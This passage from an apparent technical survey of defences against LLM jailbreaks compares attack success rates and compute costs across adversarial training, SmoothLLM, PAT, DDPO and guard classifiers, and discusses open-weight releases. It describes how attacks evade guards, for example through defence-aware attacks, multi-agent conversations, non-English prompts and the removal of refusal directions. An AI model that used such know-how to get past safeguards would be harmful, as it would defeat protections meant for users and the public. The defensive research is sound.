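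Attacks that rewrote the request succeeded more often, usually within the first few attempts. Fable 5 was safer overall than Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, was the least safe of the three. However, on requests concerning child safety, TAP succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

Some of Fable 5's good results also came from returning no text, which it did for 44% of the PAP and TAP prompts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that did get a reply, TAP, which searches repeatedly, had similar success rates of 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. The rates for PAP, which uses a single persuasive rewrite, still differed widely, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

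#### How the study counted successes

An automatic scorer first flagged answers that might be successful attacks. Five language models from different companies then classified the flagged answers, and an attack counted only if at least four models classified it as successful. This is stricter than using one model, but it still misses any harmful answers that the scorer didn't flag. No one has checked the results against human labels on a large scale.

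The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the flagged answers and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate however many votes Franco required. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three votes were required, but better with one or two.

Comparisons with Fable 5.1 are also harder to interpret because a newer language model wrote the attacks on it. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should raise success rates about equally for PAP and TAP, but it could help PAP more, since PAP gets only one attempt while TAP can correct its mistakes. Franco also says that the TAP gap between the two Fable models disappears among answered prompts, but the study's figures for those prompts are 9.7% and 12.1%. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the apparent decline in safety comes from Fable 5.1 itself.

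## The cost of fine-tuning each model, and ways to avoid it

Adversarial training changes the weights of one model, so a developer who replaces that model has to repeat the training. A wrapper around the model usually needs no new training, but it adds computation to every query. Which is cheaper depends largely on how many queries the model answers before the developer replaces it.

### What each new target model requires

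The developer needs access to the weights, then has to search for attacks, train and test.

| Task | What the developer must redo | What the developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Finding attacks | The search, because it depends on the current weights | Harmful requests and refusals, perhaps old suffixes |
| Training | The fine-tuning | Code, harmless conversations, a first guess at the settings |
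| Testing robustness | Attacks on the newly trained model | Test requests and the judge |
| Testing utility and over-refusal | The model's answers | Test prompts |

Old suffixes probably help only as starting points, since suffixes failed to transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2 in Meade and colleagues' tests. R2D2 can reuse suffixes because the model changes little between training steps, but a newly pretrained model may differ too much from the previous one for this to work.

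Settings don't carry over reliably from one model to another either. Adding WARDEN to CAT made Zephyr refuse fewer harmless requests but made Llama 3 refuse more. Results can also differ between two runs of the same method on the same model, so a developer has to test each fine-tuned model.

Testing a model against jailbreak attacks can take more computation than fine-tuning it. A GCG test on all 400 HarmBench requests takes about 133 GPU-hours, nearly 200 times as much as a CAT training run.

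These figures come from models with about seven billion parameters. More recently, SecPO, which trains against prompt injection, took 288 GPU-hours on Llama 3.1 8B, using faster processors than R2D2 did. Developers of the largest models rarely publish how much computation their own adversarial training takes. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly ten times as much computation per token as a 7-billion one, so R2D2's procedure would take well over 1,000 GPU-hours on it if nothing else changed.

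### When smoothing costs more than fine-tuning

Suppose that one answer takes one GPU-second. SmoothLLM with ten copies needs nine extra answers per query, which is nine GPU-seconds. If fine-tuning takes C GPU-hours, each query needs k extra answers, and each answer takes t GPU-seconds, the two defences cost the same after

$$Q=\frac{3600\,C}{k\,t}$$

queries. For R2D2, which took 128 GPU-hours, this is 3,600 × 128 / 9 = 51,200 queries. A service with 1,000 queries a day would reach that number in 51 days, and one with a million a day in about 74 minutes. For CAT, which took about 0.7 GPU-hours, the number is only 280.

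Q stays roughly the same as model size grows, because a model ten times as large takes about ten times as long both to train and to run.

The number of models matters more. Suppose a company runs 20 models that each answer 2,000 queries a month, and it replaces them every six months. Smoothing would take 100 GPU-hours a month for all 20, or 600 over the six months. Training all 20 once with R2D2 would take 2,560 GPU-hours.

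The calculation leaves out training costs such as failed runs, tests and staff time. It also overstates the cost of smoothing if the extra answers can stop early. If the judge only checks for a refusal in the first 20 tokens of a 400-token answer, the wrapper has to finish only one answer. The other nine would together take about 0.45 GPU-seconds, ignoring the time to read the prompt, and Q would rise to about a million. This shortcut would miss answers that start to comply and then refuse.

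The two defences also differ in quality, which the example doesn't account for. Both do well against GCG and much worse against PAIR, but SmoothLLM often worsens answers to harmless prompts. A developer might reasonably pay more for the defence that does less damage to the answers its own users get.

### A trained prefix: Prompt Adversarial Tuning

Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) trains a short piece of text instead of the weights. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, search for a 15-token prefix that the developer puts in front of every user's prompt. They search at the same time for a 20-token attack suffix, and alternate between the two for 100 rounds. The suffix should make the model give a harmful answer. The prefix, d, should minimise

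$$\alpha\,L_{\text{harmless}}(d)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{refusal}}(d)$$

where L_harmless is small when the model still gives good answers to ordinary questions, and L_refusal is small when it refuses harmful requests that carry the current suffix. The constant α sets the balance. In the team's tests, a smaller α made the model harder to jailbreak but less useful.

Both searches use GCG's method of trying replacement tokens, so finding a prefix takes a lot of computation. If each round tests 512 candidates for the suffix and 512 for the prefix, on 25 prompts of each kind, the search takes about 3.8 million passes through the model, while CAT takes 234,000. PAT therefore uses less computation than CAT only if one prefix can protect many models.

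#### How well the prefix transfers

Mo and colleagues made a prefix for each of four open models and tested every prefix on all four. ICA prompts include examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, and the ranges cover the prefixes made for the other three models.

| Target model | GCG, own prefix | GCG, others | ICA, own prefix | ICA, others | PAIR, own prefix | PAIR, others |
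|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 6–9 | 0 | 0–2 | 3 | 6–9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 | 2–3 | 0 | 1–7 | 1 | 5–8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 18–28 | 15 | 24–32 | 4 | 5–8 |

The prefixes transferred well to Vicuna, where GCG had succeeded 92% of the time without a defence. They transferred worst to Mistral, although even Mistral's own prefix left ICA succeeding 15% of the time. There is little evidence for Mo and colleagues' suggestion that prefixes transfer better between the two Llama models because the models are similar, since Llama 2 did well with every prefix and the Llama 2 prefix was barely better than Vicuna's on Llama 3.

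The team also trained a prefix on two Vicuna models and used it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights they couldn't access. The average success rate of five attacks fell from 42% to 3% on GPT-3.5 and from 15% to 1% on GPT-4. A plain-English reminder to be responsible lowered the rates nearly as much, to 6% and 4%. However, it reduced GPT-4's MT-Bench score from 9.3 to 6.3, while the trained prefix reduced it only to 8.8.

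These results assume that attackers don't know the prefix. When the team ran attacks with knowledge of the defence, success rates were 18% to 37% on Vicuna and 9% to 15% on Llama 2, compared with at most 5% without that knowledge. Mo and colleagues argue that defending against fully informed attackers is too demanding a goal, and that developers can keep the prefix secret. Secrecy matters more when models share a prefix, because one leak would expose them all.

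### DDPO: a defence vector for each prompt

PAT did much worse in a later test. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the paper's own method, DDPO, which generates a different protective embedding for each prompt. The first three columns of figures show average attack success rates, in percent, over nine kinds of harmful prompt, including plain requests. The last three show the percentage of 500 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that each model answered.

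| Model | No defence | PAT | DDPO | Harmless answered, no defence | Harmless answered, PAT | Harmless answered, DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 86.8 | 94.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4 | 21.3 | 0.7 | 90.9 | 79.0 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 93.2 |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.2 | 69.3 | 1.0 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 95.6 |

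PAT made almost no difference on OpenChat and did not help on DeepSeek. The two papers also differ on how much it harms ordinary use. PAT lowered Llama 2's MMLU score by 0.3 points in Mo and colleagues' test and by 12 points in this one. Each team was comparing its own method with rivals, and such a large gap suggests that they set PAT up differently.

#### How DDPO works

DDPO leaves the target model's weights unchanged and trains a small network that works inside it.

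1. The developer runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and finds the layer where their activations differ most.
2. For each new prompt, the small network takes the activation of the last token at that layer and turns it into one new vector.
3. The system places this vector after the prompt, as if it were the activation of an extra token, and the remaining layers process it with the rest.
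4. The model reuses the same vector for every token of its answer.

During training, the network learns to produce vectors that make the model refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones normally. For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the network has about four million parameters, or roughly 0.05% as many as an eight-billion-parameter model. Obidov and colleagues trained it with only 50 GCG and handwritten jailbreak prompts, and the protection extended to seven kinds of prompt left out of training.

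The benefit depends on making a new vector for each prompt. With a single fixed vector trained on the same data, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on Vicuna and 79% on OpenChat, which is worse than with no defence.

Unlike most wrappers, DDPO doesn't rely on the target model to refuse reliably. OpenChat answered 63% of plain harmful requests without a defence and 1.3% with DDPO. The small network behaves much like a guard classifier that can trigger a refusal from inside the model.

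#### Whether it must be trained again

DDPO almost certainly needs new training for each target model. The best layer varied by model, from 62% to 81% of the way through. The network is also trained on one model's activations, and another model may represent the same request with quite different numbers. If the second model's activations have a different length, the network can't take them as input. The network might still work on a lightly fine-tuned version of the same model, but Obidov and colleagues didn't test any transfer between models.

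The developer also needs the weights, both to train the network and to insert its vectors. This method takes less compute than adversarial training because the network is tiny and training it requires no new search for attacks. Skipping this search may also be a weakness. The tests appear to use prompts prepared in advance, so they don't show what happens when an attacker runs GCG with the small network in place.

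### A separate guard model

A guard classifier checks the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It can work without access to the target model's weights, and a developer can use the same guard for several models. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer can retrain the guard instead of the target models.

#### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a guard model can learn from a few successful jailbreaks. They assumed that a developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards but can't stop it in time. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write variants of each jailbreak that applied the same strategy to other harmful requests, with 1,000 generation attempts per strategy. The team then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter classifier, on the variants and ordinary user prompts.

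The tests paired the guard with GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and covered six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and a gradual multi-turn attack. Given one example of each strategy, the guard reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of attack and more than 15 for new variants. The refusal rate on harmless prompts rose only slightly.

Adding the variants to the original examples cut the guard's average attack success rate from 12% to about 1.3%. A list of automatically written text patterns also did well on the original attacks but worse on the new variants, probably because it matched wording that the variants changed.

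The factor of 15 doesn't measure protection against wholly new strategies. For example, the guard was tested on Morse code after training on other ciphers (a Caesar cipher or character codes). Peng and colleagues also took the harmless training and test prompts from the same collection, which may make the refusal rate look better than it would be on other prompts.

It's also unclear how well one trained guard can protect several targets. For GPT-4o, the team left out an attack that never worked on that model, which suggests that they trained a separate guard for each target on the attacks that had worked against it. A stronger test would be to train a guard on jailbreaks of one model and use it to protect another.

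Even if the guard transfers perfectly, an attack has to succeed against someone first. Peng and colleagues point out that this is serious when one harmful answer can do great damage. The approach suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers.

#### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The developer can therefore update the rules and generate new training data without waiting for an attack.

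*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first system, which has one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier checks each answer while the target model is still writing it, so users don't have to wait for the complete answer before the check begins. It can stop many kinds of jailbreak because a harmful answer may look much the same whether the attacker used a GCG suffix or a long list of examples. The prompt classifier is meant to catch attempts to get around the answer classifier, such as requests for a disguised answer.

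*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports a newer version that checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that seems innocent by itself may be harmful in context. The system runs classifiers that need little compute on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. If the first check uses 1% as much compute as the second and sends on 1.5% of exchanges, for example, the system uses on average 2.5% of the compute needed to run the second check every time.

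The real system also used 40 times less computation than a classifier that checks every exchange in full. That figure compares two guards, so it doesn't measure how much computation the system adds to an unguarded model.

The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Most traffic has nothing to do with dangerous subjects, so the rate could be much higher for a biologist than for the average user. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, human testers found no jailbreak that made the system answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. This is strong evidence against a jailbreak that works on every question, but an attack that got seven answers would not have counted, and some attackers need only one.

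The linear probes in this new system are also less portable, because they read the target model's activations and so need new training for each model, like DDPO's network. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff, since training a linear probe takes very little computation. But the guard that takes the least computation for a given model may not work with every model.

#### Delay, false alarms and coverage

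Independent tests of publicly available guards are less encouraging. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, compared 13 set-ups on Llama 3 8B against nine attacks. One attack, X-Teaming, uses several language-model agents to plan a conversation and revise it as the target replies. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with X-Teaming separate from the other eight attacks.

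| Guard | What it checks | Average of eight attacks | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2 | 91 |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 14.2 | 91 |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 7.0 | 91 |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 4.1 | 96 |
| WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 5.9 | 95 |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 3.7 | 92 |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt and answer | 4.0 | 95 |

The better guards stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks in the group of eight but none of X-Teaming's. A method that uses the target model's gradients had the best result against X-Teaming, at 64%.

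Attack success rates can also be low when a guard misses most harmful prompts. The team also tested 315 harmful prompts in Bengali from an existing collection. Llama Guard let through 95% of them and Prompt Guard let through all of them, yet at most 4.4% succeeded because Llama 3 rarely gave a fully harmful answer. The same guards could do much worse with a target model that answers such requests, so a guard that can be used with any model may not protect each one equally well.

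Most guards added no more than half a second to an ordinary query. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was among the slowest and used the most memory. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, WildGuard's false alarm rate was above 10% when it checked only the prompt and below 5% when it also checked the answer. Checking the answer takes longer because the guard has to wait for it.

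*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a commercial language model to compare prompts and answers with a growing collection of known jailbreaks and descriptions of attack methods. The developer updates the collection instead of retraining the guard. With three older target models, GuardrailAgent detected 93% to 94% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 69% to 73% for Llama Guard 4, but it also wrongly flagged more harmless prompts (1.6% compared with 0.1%).

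The detection rates include prompts that the target would have refused anyway. Among prompts that produced harmful answers from one of the targets, GuardrailAgent caught 88.5% and Llama Guard 4 caught 64.8%. Nearly all of GuardrailAgent's detections came from checking the prompt. Of the harmful prompts that the prompt check missed, the answer check caught only 16%.

GuardrailAgent started with an empty collection and reached an average detection rate of 80% after about 90 jailbreak prompts. It learned fixed templates quickly but did much worse on PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more in wording. This gap between known and unfamiliar attacks is common, but with GuardrailAgent a developer can narrow it without changing any model's weights.

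GuardrailAgent takes about 10 seconds to check each harmless query, at a cost of about $0.009. At $2 per GPU-hour, SmoothLLM's nine extra GPU-seconds in the worked example cost about $0.005, so GuardrailAgent is more expensive. R2D2's training run would cost $256 at the same price, enough to pay for about 28,000 GuardrailAgent checks. Llama Guard and similar classifiers take far less computation per query, so they are a cheap way to avoid retraining, but they will miss more attacks.

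### When the weights are public

All of these alternatives require the defender to control the system that runs the model. A company that hosts an open model can put a guard in front of it that customers can't switch off. But someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the guard, PAT's prefix, or DDPO's small network.

Adversarial training at least stays in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model has to actively overcome it, though that may not be very hard. Xhonneux and colleagues broke every model they had trained once they removed the limit on changes to the embeddings, and anyone with the weights can do the same. A downloader can also remove internal directions that control refusal or fine-tune the model on harmful answers. Like other refusal training, adversarial training leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place.

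*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two other options, which are to remove the dangerous ability from the model or to stop attackers from getting the weights. Removing the ability would protect even a downloaded model, but researchers haven't yet found a reliable way to do it, and it may also damage useful abilities. Google DeepMind's plan combines refusal training with monitoring, limits on who can use a dangerous model, and security against theft. A developer who publishes the weights loses the monitoring, access limits and theft protection for every copy that someone else runs.
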